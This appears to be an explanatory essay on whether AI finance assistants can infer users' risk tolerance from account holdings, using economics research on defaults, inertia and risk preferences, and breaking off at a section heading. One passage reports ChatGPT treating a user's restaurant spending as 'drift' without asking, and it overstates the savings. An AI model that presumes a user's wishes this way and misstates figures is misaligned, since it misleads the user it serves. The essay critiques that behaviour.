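# Inferring a user's risk tolerance from behavior that may not show it

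## What a long-lived assistant sees, and the ideas needed to read it

Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty about outcomes a person is willing to accept for a higher average result. In personal finance, it mainly affects how to divide long-term savings between shares and steadier holdings such as bonds and cash. Shares tend to earn more but can lose a third of their value in a bad year. Financial advisers usually estimate risk tolerance by asking the client. An AI assistant that can read the client's accounts can also look at what the client already holds, buys and leaves alone. A long-lived assistant, which keeps a record of one user over months or years and uses it in later advice or action, could gather far more of this evidence than any questionnaire.

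How far the assistant can trust the evidence depends on how the behavior came about. Suppose a saver has $50,000 in a workplace retirement account. The employer put the money in the plan's default fund (a default is what happens if a person does nothing). The fund holds 20% of its assets in shares, so the saver's equity share, the fraction of savings held in shares, is also 20%. The saver has changed nothing for 60 months. An assistant might conclude that the saver is cautious, and then rely on that conclusion when advising on the next employer's plan or on how much insurance to buy. The saver may be cautious, but may also never have thought about the matter.

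### What the current products can see

On May 15, 2026, OpenAI released a preview feature that lets ChatGPT access users' financial accounts. It was first available to US Pro subscribers, and OpenAI extended it to the Plus plan on June 25. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, and ChatGPT can then access their balances, transactions, investments and liabilities. The connections cover more than 12,000 institutions. Quartz named Schwab and Fidelity among them, both of which hold retirement savings for many Americans. The feature has since become available to users who don't pay, as OpenAI's help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, lists the Free and Go plans alongside Plus and Pro.

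This feature gives ChatGPT read-only access, so it cannot move money, make trades or change retirement contributions. Separate third-party plugins, with their own account connections and confirmations, can support trades, so a user may also have a tool that can act on their accounts. OpenAI itself wants to go beyond read-only access, and says it aims to help users "take action towards improving their financial lives".

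The product is relevant to a long-lived assistant because it stores "financial memories", details that the user shares and ChatGPT saves for later conversations, such as that the user is saving for a car, owes money to their parents or wants to keep a certain sum in checking. Users can view and delete these memories. If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but financial information in past conversations stays until the user removes it. OpenAI also warns that, for ChatGPT's memory in general, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. A remark about the user's caution in a conversation could therefore outlast the account data it was based on.

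Anthropic began rolling out a personal finance feature for its assistant Claude on November 5, 2026, as a beta for US subscribers on three paid plans. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) says Claude can see a connected account's identifying details (the bank and the last four digits of the account number, for example), its balance, any credit limit, and up to two years of transactions. Claude cannot move, manage or invest the money, and Anthropic says the feature "isn't designed to give investment advice". Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* describes a general memory profile that carries over between conversations and that users can ask Claude to add to. Google's assistant Gemini can also analyze spending through Google Wallet, according to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*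 (2026).

Claude and ChatGPT differ in what they can see of an investment account. Claude can read the balance but not the holdings or trades, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026), which cites Anthropic's Help Center. In *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, Ehsan (2026) tells readers near retirement that Claude therefore cannot review an individual retirement account. In the saver's case, Claude would see the $50,000 but not that 20% of it is in shares. ChatGPT could show the 20%, since its dashboard breaks a portfolio down by type of asset, but only if the plan's provider shares the holdings. OpenAI cautions that some institutions share balances without holdings, and that some supply only a limited history.

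Neither assistant has had time to observe anyone for 60 months. The oldest ChatGPT connection is less than seven months old, and Claude's transaction history goes back 24 months at most. It will be some years before an assistant has a saver's whole record, unless the plan's provider supplies the earlier data. Even a complete record might not show who picked the fund, which is the most useful fact about the account. The data that OpenAI lists would show a holding, but a holding looks the same whether the saver or the employer chose it.

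OpenAI's announcement does not describe a function for inferring users' risk tolerance. Its account of financial memories covers what users tell ChatGPT and does not mention traits that ChatGPT works out from their holdings. Anthropic presents its feature as help with spending, bills and balances. It would be wrong to assume that either company has built a risk profiler, but the assistant can still infer risk tolerance during an ordinary conversation. One of the questions OpenAI suggests to users is "How is my portfolio allocated?", and a natural follow-up is whether the allocation is right for them. Nobody can answer that without some view of the user's risk tolerance, and the portfolio is the most readily available evidence.

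OpenAI's announcement also contains an example of an assistant reading wishes off behavior, though it concerns spending. A user asks for a plan to save a little more. ChatGPT tabulates the user's spending from February 1 to May 9, with a column for what each amount "suggests", and finds $1,620 of dining and drinks. It calls dining one of the easiest places for spending to "drift" and proposes a cap of $450 a month. The user may have drifted, or may love restaurants and regard them as money well spent; ChatGPT does not ask. (The arithmetic is loose too. The user was spending about $500 a month on dining, so the cap would save around $50, where the plan promises $150 to $250.)

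### From a choice to a preference

Such readings rely on what economists call revealed preference, the inference that a person prefers what they chose to what they could have chosen instead. Someone who buys an apple when a pear costs the same presumably likes apples better, at least that day.

Describing attitudes to risk also requires expected utility, a method of ranking uncertain prospects, because people can't choose an outcome directly when outcomes are uncertain. The method assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how much the person values it. It then multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results for each prospect. The person prefers the prospect with the higher total.

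Suppose that someone with $50,000 can take a bet at even odds that will leave them with either $60,000 or $42,000. The average outcome is $51,000, so the bet is favorable in dollars. Set the utility of $50,000 at 100, and say that this person puts $60,000 at 110 and $42,000 at 86. The bet's expected utility is then

½ × 110 + ½ × 86 = 98,

which is below 100, and the person declines. A second person, who minds the loss less and puts $42,000 at 92, arrives at 101 and accepts. Neither is making an error. They differ in taste.

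An observer can work backwards from a person's choice to their utilities. If the person refuses the bet, then ½*u*(60,000) + ½*u*(42,000) is less than *u*(50,000), where *u* is utility. Losing $8,000 would therefore lower the person's utility by more than gaining $10,000 would raise it. From enough choices of this kind, the observer can estimate the person's relative risk aversion (γ), a number that is higher for people who tolerate less risk. These inferences assume that the person considered the bet. Someone who threw away the letter offering the bet unread also ends up with $50,000 and no bet, but the observer learns nothing about their utilities.

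The method is attractive for an assistant because behavior is plentiful. Two years of card payments contain thousands of small decisions, while a risk questionnaire has perhaps a dozen items. People also describe themselves badly. Someone who has never lived through a market crash can only guess how they would take one, and the guess can change with the wording of the question. Buyers spend real money on a purchase, but lose nothing at the time by answering a form wrongly. Many users may also have little other information to offer. Ehsan reports a figure from Plaid that nearly two-thirds of the US users who linked accounts to AI assistants through its service had never used a personal finance app that runs on it. Plaid earns money from these connections, and these users may have managed their money in other ways. But if assistants are reaching people who previously gave their finances little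 attention, much of what they find in the accounts will not be the result of a decision.

### Two savers with the same record

Unlike making a card payment, staying in a fund takes no action. The saver's statements show the same fund for 60 months, and two quite different people could have produced them. One read the plan's brochure in the first week, saw that the fund held 20% in shares, thought that was about right and never had reason to revisit it. The other never opened the brochure. Economists call the second case inattention, which means failing to consider a decision, or some of its options, at the time it could be made.

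Whether 60 months without a change are stronger evidence than one month depends on how likely the saver is to look at the account and act. Suppose an assistant starts at even odds between two possibilities: the saver is content with 20% in shares, or would want more if they looked into it. A content saver never switches. A saver who would want more has some chance each month of looking and acting. If that chance is 5%, the probability of 60 months without a change is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, and the assistant can be 96% confident that the saver is content. If the chance is 0.5%, the probability of no change is 74%, and the assistant's confidence rises only to 57%. If the saver never looks, it stays at 50% however many years go by.

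The strength of the evidence thus depends almost entirely on how often the saver pays attention, which a record of no changes does not show. An assistant has to learn that from another source, such as logins or the saver's own account of what happened.

Suppose the employer had offered the same two funds but made the one with 60% in shares the default, instead of the one with 20%. Economists call the default a frame, which is a feature of the choice situation that can change what people choose without changing the outcomes on offer. The saver who read the brochure would have switched to the 20% fund, if the paperwork was not too much trouble. The saver who never opened it would have stayed in the 60% fund, and an assistant that judged risk tolerance from the holding alone would now describe the same person as bold.

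Much of the confusion about such cases comes from conflating two tasks an assistant might have, predicting what the user will do and finding out what would serve the user's welfare. Welfare here means how well things go for the user, judged by the user's own aims. The saver's record is excellent for prediction. After 60 months without a change, a forecast of no change in month 61 is very likely to be right, both for the careful reader and for the person who never looked. A system that learned only to make this forecast could score almost perfectly without any information on which fund would suit either of them.

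Expert grading alone can't establish whether an assistant has inferred a user's risk tolerance correctly. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to evaluate its product, and GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100 on a composite of answer quality and accuracy. Professionals can spot a wrong figure or a missing warning, but they would need to know from another source what the user wanted to judge whether an answer fits the user's appetite for risk.

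Moving the saver from 20% to 60% in shares would raise the amount in shares from $10,000 to $30,000. If shares then fell by 30% while everything else held steady, the account would lose $9,000 instead of $3,000, and a saver who had deliberately chosen the cautious fund would have good reason to be angry with the assistant that recommended the move. If shares instead earned four percentage points a year more than the other holdings, a saver who never chose the cautious fund and would gladly have taken the risk would miss out on about $800 a year, at the current balance, by staying at 20%.

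## Risk tolerance as a number read off a choice

To turn the saver's 20% into a measure of caution, economists start from the value of one more dollar. An extra $1,000 means more to most people when they have little than when they have a lot, and relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly its value falls. If a person's wealth rises by 1%, the utility of one more dollar falls by about γ%. In symbols,

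γ = −W × u″(W) / u′(W),

where W is wealth, u′(W) is the utility that one more dollar adds, and u″(W) is the rate at which that amount changes as wealth grows. Someone with a γ of 0 values every dollar equally and cares only about averages. With a γ of 2.5, doubling a person's wealth cuts the value of an extra dollar to about a sixth. With a γ of 9.3, it cuts the value to about one part in 630.

A single yes-or-no choice only puts a limit on γ. If γ is the same at every level of wealth, the person with $50,000 who is offered an even chance of ending up with $60,000 or $42,000 would be indifferent to the bet at a γ of about 1.25. A refusal therefore means the person's γ is above 1.25, possibly far above.

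The same bet helps explain how a portfolio can give a more exact estimate of risk tolerance. The bet leaves the person up 20% or down 16%, an average gain of 2%. Each outcome is 18 percentage points from that average. This typical distance is the volatility, and its square, 0.0324, is the variance. For risks of this size, ranking prospects by expected utility is almost exactly the same as ranking them by average return minus a deduction for risk, ½ × γ × variance. At a γ of 1.25, the deduction is 2%, which cancels the average gain, so the person is indifferent, as before.

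### The portfolio rule

Now let the person divide their savings between shares and a safe holding. Write *s* for the equity share, *m* for the extra return they expect from shares, and *v* for the variance of share returns. The average return on the account is the safe return plus *s* × *m*. Its variance is *s*² × *v*, because halving the equity share halves every swing and so quarters the squares. After the deduction for risk, the account is worth

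safe return + *s* × *m* − ½ × γ × *s*² × *v*.

Raising the share slightly adds to the average return at the rate *m*, whatever the share already is. It adds to the deduction at the rate γ × *s* × *v*, which starts at zero and climbs as the share grows. The person does best to keep adding shares until the two rates are equal, where *m* = γ × *s* × *v*. Rearranging gives the standard rule:

equity share = *m* / (γ × *v*).

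Harry Markowitz set out the trade-off between average and variance in 1952, and Robert Merton extended it to investing over a lifetime around 1970.

Suppose that shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than safe holdings on average, with a volatility of 18%, and treat the other 80% of the saver's fund as safe. Working backwards from the saver's share,

γ = 0.06 / (0.20 × 0.0324) ≈ 9.3.

Someone with a γ of 2.5 would hold 0.06 / (2.5 × 0.0324), or about 74%, in shares. Choukhmane and de Silva estimated that γ in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?* from how savers in 401(k) plans, the usual American workplace retirement accounts, responded to different default funds. Other recent estimates for investors run from about 3 to a little over 7. An assistant that took the saver's 20% at face value would conclude that the saver was exceptionally cautious.

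That conclusion assumes the saver could have put any percentage in shares. If the plan offered only two funds, with 20% and 60% in shares, and did not let savers mix them, even a careful reader of the brochure would reveal much less. Choosing the 20% fund would mean only that the saver would ideally hold less than 40% in shares, and so γ was above about 4.6.

The rule is also hard to apply to people who own no shares. As long as someone expects shares to earn more than safe holdings, the rule puts some of their money in shares, however large γ is. Yet many people hold none, which *Molecular Genetics Risk Aversion Return Perceptions and Stock Market Participation* calls particularly puzzling. Either these people expect no extra return from shares, or something outside the rule keeps them from buying.

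### Beliefs hidden in the number

The 6% and the 18% above were the assistant's figures. A saver who chose the fund deliberately would have acted on their own expectations, which the account does not record. If the saver expected shares to earn 2 points more than safe holdings, the same 20% would give a γ of about 3.1. A person who expected a 6-point advantage and held 60% in shares would have the same γ. The table applies the rule to eight savers who all hold 20% in shares.

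| Extra return the saver expects | γ if the saver expects 18% volatility | γ if the saver expects 30% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 4% | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 6% | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| 8% | 12.3 | 4.4 |

Beliefs vary a good deal in practice. Egan, MacKay and Yang (2021) studied the holdings of 70,000 401(k) plans from 2009 to 2019 in *What Drives Variation in Investor Portfolios?*. The average plan had 44% of its assets in US share funds, with a range from 17% at the 10th percentile to 64% at the 90th. The researchers wanted to know how much of this spread came from risk aversion and how much from differing beliefs about the funds' returns.

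They separated risk aversion, γ, from expectations by looking at fees. A fee comes straight off a fund's return, so an investor should respond to a higher fee by holding less of the fund, and how much less depends on γ. Suppose two savers both hold 20% in shares, one with a γ of 9.3 who expects an extra 6%, the other with a γ of 3.1 who expects an extra 2%. If the fee on shares rises by a tenth of a percentage point, under the rule the first saver would cut that holding by about 0.3 percentage points and the second by a full point. They could estimate γ from many such responses, then solve for the expectations that would explain the holdings. This works only if fees don't reflect what investors expect of a fund, so the researchers used the part of a fund's fee that they could predict from what the same provider charged on its funds in other categories.

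Differences in beliefs accounted for twice as much of the variation in holdings as differences in risk aversion. Average risk aversion (γ) was close to 4 across all plans. In 2019, it was 3.5 at the electric truck maker Rivian and 3.3 at the candy company Jelly Belly. But Rivian's employees invested as if they expected a large US share fund to return 8.09%, and Jelly Belly's as if they expected 4.45% from the same fund. An observer who assumed that everyone shared one forecast would have described Jelly Belly's employees as much more risk-averse.

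These are averages for whole plans, and the model assumes a single γ within each plan, so the two-to-one ratio does not describe individuals. The model's "beliefs" also include any mistake an investor makes in optimizing, as Egan, MacKay and Yang (2023) acknowledge in slides for a talk on the work. They add that investors who ignore fees come out of the model as highly risk averse, and this would include a saver who never read the brochure. The researchers left out target-date funds, which shift from shares to bonds as retirement approaches, because these are the default in most plans. They also got similar results from newly created plans with no default, where people had to choose.

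Asking people what they expect only partly solves the problem. Egan and colleagues cite a survey of Vanguard clients by Giglio and others, in which people who expected one percentage point more from the stock market held 1.3 to 3.6 points more in shares, depending on the type of investor. At a γ of 4 and a volatility of 18%, the rule predicts nearly 8 points. Even people with definite views seem to act on them only partly, so an assistant that corrected for a saver's stated forecast would still be using a formula the saver did not follow closely.

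### What else a cautious portfolio can mean

Financial advisers distinguish risk tolerance from risk capacity, which is how large a loss a person could bear without giving up something they need. A saver can be relaxed about risk and still have little capacity for it. Suppose the saver will retire next year and must still have at least $36,500 of the $50,000 by then. They keep that sum safe and invest the other $13,500 as someone with a γ of 2.5 would, with 74% in shares. That puts $10,000 in shares, or 20% of the account. An assistant that applied the rule to the whole balance would again infer a γ of 9.3, and would then treat the saver as that cautious even with money they could afford to lose.

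Outside wealth can distort the estimate just as badly. If the saver also has $50,000 in a share index fund at another broker, they hold $60,000 of their $100,000 in shares and their γ is about 3.1. If the other $50,000 is in cash, they hold only 10% of their money in shares and their γ is 18.5. An assistant connected only to the first account can't tell these two cases apart.

Future pay is also a form of wealth, and often the largest. A person likely to lose their job in a recession already bears some of the risk that shares carry, and so has reason to hold fewer of them. But people probably don't take this into account. Egan and colleagues found that 401(k) investors behaved as if they ignored the risk to their pay. The median equity share was highest in the information sector, at 62.6%, and lowest in public administration, at 53.1%, even though government jobs are unlikely to be the riskiest.

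Risk perception is how dangerous the person believes shares to be. It enters the rule through the variance, as the right-hand column of the table shows. It can change while tolerance stays the same, although the two often move together. *How return and risk experiences shape investor beliefs and preferences* matched the trading records of brokerage clients with monthly surveys. After good returns, clients expected higher returns, saw less risk and reported more tolerance for it. Each of these changes would lead them to buy shares, so someone who saw only the purchase could not tell which had occurred, or whether the new attitude would last through a bad year.

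Loss aversion means minding a loss more than an equal gain, measured from where the person stands now. A loss-averse saver might avoid shares because the annual statement would sometimes show a fall, even if the sum hardly affected their total wealth. The portfolio rule has no term for loss aversion, so the estimate of γ includes its effect. Separating it out takes strong assumptions. Without them, Barseghyan (2011), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, could not distinguish loss aversion from a tendency to give probabilities the wrong weight when people chose their insurance deductible, the part of a loss they pay themselves.

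Some people's choices fit no value of γ. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report on matching AI agents to their users' attitudes to risk, describe a famous pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Under expected utility, the first preference requires

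0.11 × *u*($1m) > 0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.01 × *u*($0),

and the second requires the reverse. No set of utilities satisfies both. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that an attitude to risk is more than a view of what money is worth. They also distinguish dislike of bad outcomes from dislike of unknown probabilities. A saver could hold 20% in shares because they don't believe anyone's probabilities for the stock market, and might still accept a fair amount of risk at a casino, where they know the odds.

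### Whether one person has one risk tolerance

If the saver did have a stable γ, an assistant could learn it from the retirement account and use it when advising on insurance. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) tested something close to this by comparing six decisions by each of 12,752 employees of the aluminum producer Alcoa: how much health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance to take, and how much of their 401(k) contributions to put in the safest funds. For each pair, they calculated a correlation, which is 1 when the most cautious people in one decision are also the most cautious in the other and 0 when there is no connection.

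The average correlation was between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the method. Choices about similar kinds of insurance were more closely related, with a correlation of up to 0.77 between the two types of disability cover. Retirement account choices had a correlation of 0.07 or less with every kind of insurance. The five insurance decisions together explained 0.4% of the variation in how employees invested their contributions, while age, pay and other personal details explained about 4%. On these figures, knowing that a saver holds few shares would barely help an assistant guess how much insurance they want.

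One possible reason is that some choices were out of date. Alcoa introduced new health, drug and dental options in 2004, so employees had to reconsider those choices, but it did not change the 401(k) menu, and only about a quarter of employees changed their allocation that year. The link between health insurance and 401(k) choices was somewhat stronger among employees who had rebalanced their accounts (0.08, against 0.05 for the rest). But it was no stronger among recent hires, who had made all six decisions within the previous two years. Out-of-date choices therefore don't seem to be the main explanation, though new employees can also accept a default without making an active choice.

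Einav and colleagues regard their average correlations as fairly high, with good reason. Plans come in a few levels of coverage at different prices, so even people with a perfectly stable attitude to risk would not rank in the same order in every domain. The researchers also found a correlation of only 0.20 between employees' health insurance choices in 2003 and their choices in 2004, when the menu changed. Between 2004 and 2005, when employees could simply keep the plans they had, the correlations were more than four times as high, at 0.85 to 0.9. The researchers attributed this to inertia.

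These comparisons all concern rankings. An assistant that applies a γ of 9.3 from one decision to another also needs the level to stay the same, which is a stricter requirement. In the model of choice that Einav and colleagues fitted, a single γ per person could account for all six decisions of just over 30% of employees, and only after allowing for a bias in each domain that everyone shared. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) tested the level directly, using households' choices of deductible for car and home insurance. They rejected the hypothesis of a stable γ and found that many households were more risk averse about their homes than about their cars.

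That test assumed that households knew their true chance of a claim and followed expected utility, so a failure of either assumption could have produced the result. Members of the same team followed it with two more papers. *Inference under stability of risk preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum, 2016) assumed stability instead of testing it, allowed for models other than expected utility, and worked out the range of preferences that could explain each household's choices in three kinds of cover. *Different Contexts* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) returned to households' rankings and added liability insurance, where the sums are much larger. Those rankings were stable across decisions with similar stakes but not across decisions with very different ones. This is a reason not to infer someone's attitude to risk in a $50,000 retirement account from their choice of a deductible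 of a few hundred dollars, in addition to the general trouble that expected utility has with small stakes.

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared what people say about risk with what they do. They gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk taking over a day. These included questionnaires, tasks such as choosing between lotteries (mostly for real money), and counts of risky habits such as smoking and gambling. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.06 with the questionnaires and only 0.08 with one another. When the researchers ranked participants by their average performance across the tasks, the order was close to what random rankings on each task would have produced. The questionnaires correlated more strongly with one another (0.20 on average) and with the risky habits (0.13, compared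 with 0.03 for the tasks).

Yet the study also found a general factor, a shared tendency running through the questionnaires and the reported habits. It accounted for 61% of the variation that the statistical model could explain. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which drew on the same participants, reports that scores on this factor were very stable over six months, with a correlation of 0.85 among the 109 people who retook the tests. This evidence suggests that people have something like a lasting general attitude to risk, but that lottery tasks measure it poorly.

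*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the largest follow-up, is less encouraging. It pooled 358 measures from 579,114 people and found an average correlation between measures of 0.17. Behavioral tasks had a reliability of 0.25, where 1 would mean no random error, against 0.61 for questionnaires about attitudes. Random error weakens correlations, but it can't explain all of the disagreement. A task and a questionnaire with those reliabilities would still correlate at about 0.39 if they measured exactly the same trait, and correlations between different types of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, and they doubt that the measures capture the same thing.

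A retirement account involves far more of a person's own money than a laboratory task does, so the poor results from lottery tasks do not prove that the account records an assistant sees are equally uninformative. Alcoa's employees are the closer comparison, and their retirement accounts revealed little about their other choices.

Questionnaires also have limits. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (Asp, Abed and Millroth, 2026) reports a survey of 760 people about their general attitude to risk and how often they took various real risks. General attitude predicted behavior on its own, but it no longer improved the prediction once the researchers included impulsivity and sensation seeking. Attitudes to health and social risks still helped predict how often people took risks overall, but attitude to financial risk did not. Because the study was a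 single survey, it can't establish whether impulsive people take risks and describe themselves accordingly, or whether a real taste for risk explains their impulsivity, their behavior and their self-descriptions.

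## Holdings left at the default

The portfolio rule turns an equity share into a γ on the assumption that the saver compared that share with others and liked it best. But a saver can stay in a default fund for 60 months without comparing anything. The fund may suit them, or changing it may take more effort than it is worth. They may never have considered changing it, or they may have taken the employer's default as advice. The account looks the same in all four cases, but an assistant should draw a different conclusion from each.

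### Four reasons for staying put

If the saver looked at the fund and it suits them, the 20% is evidence of caution, subject to the earlier doubts about beliefs, outside wealth and money they can't afford to lose. The portfolio rule applies directly only in this case.

If changing the fund costs too much, the 20% points to a range of γ instead of a single value. Under the rule, a saver whose ideal equity share is *s*\* and who actually holds *s* loses the equivalent of

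½ × γ × *v* × (*s*\* − *s*)² × balance

each year. The loss grows with the square of the distance, so small departures from the ideal hardly matter. Suppose that the adjustment cost, which is the money, time or effort (stated in dollars) that keeps a person from changing a holding, is $160, and that the saver weighs it against one year's gain. With $50,000 in the account, anyone whose ideal share is between about 10% and 41% would stay at 20%. Their γ could be anything from 4.5 to 19.

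A saver with a γ of 2.5, who would ideally hold 74%, loses about $590 a year by holding 20%, so a $160 cost would not keep them there. When the same saver was new to the job and had $2,000 in the account, the loss was only $24 a year, so leaving the fund alone was sensible. A small balance therefore makes inaction weaker evidence that the saver is content with the default.

If the saver never considered the fund, the record contains no information about their risk tolerance, and much the same is true if they procrastinated. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. After further experiments, they attributed the effect largely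 to the mental effort of thinking through savings plans and to present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. A present-biased saver can intend every month to look into the fund the next month, so that after five years the record shows no change even though the saver wanted one throughout.

A saver who took the default as advice decided to trust the employer, so the 20% reflects the employer's judgment about a typical employee. The same saver would probably have accepted a 60% default from a different employer, and might defend either fund if an assistant asked about it.

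In the first study of automatic enrollment, *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees who joined a 401(k) plan before and after enrollment became automatic. Many of those who joined afterwards kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination, so the default was not simply what most people wanted. Madrian and Shea attributed the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. Their comparison showed that the default changed what people held, but it did not establish what they would have preferred to hold.

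### What savers do when the default changes

Choukhmane and de Silva addressed that second question in the study that produced the γ of 2.5, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2026. They had records of 4 million employees in more than 600 401(k) plans from December 2006 to December 2017. Six of the employers had been enrolling new staff in a money market fund, which holds no shares. In 2007, these employers changed the default to a target-date fund, which holds mostly shares for younger workers. The researchers compared 1,086 employees who joined in the year before the change with 1,321 who joined in the year after.

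About 95% of the employees whom the new default placed in shares kept them. If dislike of risk were keeping people out of shares, these employees should have sold. Of the employees who started in the money market fund, 42% moved into shares within a year, and 78% held shares after two years. The movement into shares is more striking because all six changes to the default came shortly before the crash of 2008.

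A second comparison covered 191 employers that switched from voluntary enrollment to automatic enrollment in a target-date fund. It included 40,337 employees who joined before the change and 52,400 who joined after. The results were similar, although the two groups also faced different obstacles to joining the plan.

To get from these figures to preferences, Choukhmane and de Silva adapted a method that Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck had developed for decisions about whether to save. Imagine each employee facing both defaults. Some would hold shares either way, and some would hold none either way. Both are consistent choosers, people who pick the same option whichever one is the default. Everyone else holds shares only if the default does. Call the three fractions *a*, *b* and *c*. With a money market default, only the first group ends up in shares. With a target-date default, the first and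 third do. After two years,

*a* = 78% and *a* + *c* = 95%,

so *b* is 5% and *c* is 17%.

No employee faced both defaults, but if the two cohorts are alike, each shows what the other would have done. If a choice that doesn't change with the default reflects a real preference, we also know what the consistent choosers prefer, but not what the 17% who follow the default prefer. The proportion of employees who prefer to hold some shares is then between 78%, if none of that 17% do, and 95%, if all of them do.

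Narrowing this range to one number requires the further assumption that people who follow the default have the same tastes as people who don't. The fraction who prefer shares is then 78 / (78 + 5), or 94%. Choukhmane and de Silva report 94% for employees three years after hiring, with an average preferred equity share of 76%. The table compares their estimates, averaged across ages, with what employees held.

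| How employees started | Held any shares in the 401(k) | Average equity share |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic enrollment | 63% | 49% |
| Money market default | 78% | 60% |
| Target-date default | 96% | 80% |
| Estimated preference | 95% | 76% |

The same arithmetic helps with people who have not moved. After one year, 58% of the money market group still held no shares, and 5% of the group would have avoided shares under either default. An employee still without shares therefore had about a one-in-twelve chance of having a settled preference for avoiding them. After two years, only 22% of the group held no shares, and the chance had risen to less than one in four because many of the people who wanted shares had bought them. These figures don't carry over exactly to a default with 20% in shares, which is a smaller departure from what most people seem to want.

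### Separating caution from cost

The 94% figure doesn't measure how risk-averse people are or how much effort it takes them to leave a default. To estimate both, Choukhmane and de Silva built a model in which workers earn wages, change or lose jobs, save for retirement and need effort to depart from a default. They then searched for the levels of risk aversion and effort that made the simulated workers match real workers most closely on 38 statistics.

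With two defaults, the model can be used to separate risk aversion from adjustment costs. If changing funds were free, the default would not affect what people held, and if it were prohibitively expensive, nobody would leave the default. If people were extremely risk-averse, those placed in a target-date fund would pay to get out. The best fit was a γ of 2.54 and an adjustment cost of $156 (rounded to 2.5 and $160 in the abstract). The cost of changing the contribution rate was higher, at $488.

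The researchers also ran the model with no adjustment costs, which is close to what an assistant does when it applies the portfolio rule to a default holding. They estimated a γ of 18.94 for employees whose default held no shares and 2.25 for those who started in a target-date fund. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so nearly all of this gap came from the employer's choice of fund. Employers have been moving to target-date defaults for years, and anyone who ignores this shift will think savers have become bolder, even if their attitudes to risk have not changed.

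The estimates have changed between versions. An earlier abstract by Choukhmane and de Silva gave a γ of 2 and an adjustment cost of $200. The 94% stayed the same because it comes from comparing the two groups and does not depend on the simulated workers. The latest γ differs from the earlier one by more than five times its standard error of 0.09, which measures sampling uncertainty. A simpler version of the model in the same paper gives a γ of 2.81 and an adjustment cost of $194. It seems safer to say that γ is between 2 and 3 than to rely on the second digit.

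A rougher check needs no simulation. By their third year, employees who had started in the money market fund held an average of 62% in shares. Even if everyone still at the default wanted no shares, employees would on average want at least 62% in shares. With the paper's figures of 5.5% for the extra return on shares and 16% for volatility, the portfolio rule gives a γ of no more than about 3.5. (The working paper puts this limit at 2.1, but the rule gives that figure for someone who holds only shares.) Both limits are far below the 9.3 that the rule gives for the saver with 20% in shares.

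The $160 is harder to interpret. It covers paperwork, thinking and anything else that makes people stay, and the researchers warn that its size depends on the setting. They argue that savers do not just pay attention at random moments, since 42% left the money market fund in the first year and only 5% left shares. But a saver who checked the account and was happy with a target-date fund would also have stayed, so the data would not show that they had looked. Random attention combined with a widespread preference for shares could therefore produce much the same gap. The study gives good evidence that inertia matters, and weaker evidence on how much of it comes from effort and how much from inattention.

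### How well the assumptions hold up

The comparison assumes that employees who joined before and after the change had similar tastes. Their ages and salaries were similar, and the employers made the change in response to a 2006 pension law, not because they were hiring different people.

It also requires that the default did not change what people wanted, and Madrian and Shea's finding about advice complicates that assumption. Choukhmane and de Silva point out that employees who left the money market fund ended up with about the same equity share as those who left the target-date fund. If the default had shaped their tastes, the money market group should have chosen less equity. The test is reasonable, but it can only include people who left, and someone who took the default as advice would have stayed.

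If many employees kept the target-date fund out of deference, the 95% at the top of the range is too high as a measure of their own tastes. The 78% at the bottom is safer, because those employees bought shares even though the employer's default contained none. They were not just copying the new default either, since employees hired before the change held similar amounts in shares after the same time at the firm, whether they were observed before or after it.

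Nobody can test directly whether people who never act want the same things as people who do. The closest evidence comes from people who acted late. In the larger sample, employees who made their first change after as long as eight years chose portfolios much like those of employees who changed in year one. The other sample shows a small hint of a difference. Its first-year figures of 42% and 5% would give 89% instead of 94%, so people who disliked shares may have acted slightly faster. For readers who reject the assumption that both groups want the same things, the researchers give a wider range of 78% to 95%. At the lower end, more than three-quarters of employees still prefer to hold some shares, but everyone without them after two years could be avoiding them by preference.

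The preferred equity share of 76% is harder to trust because it assumes that everyone who leaves a default chooses their ideal portfolio, when some may have copied a colleague or moved only part of the way to it. The figure is also an average for people with moderate incomes (the median in the data was about $36,000 in 2017), based on one account each. Most active choosers under 35 wanted more than 80% in shares, while those over 50 varied widely. According to Choukhmane and de Silva, a companion white paper treats this variation as a reason to offer older savers more personalized products. An assistant that replaced the saver's 20% with 76% would replace the employer's guess with an average of other people's preferences.

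### How long defaults last

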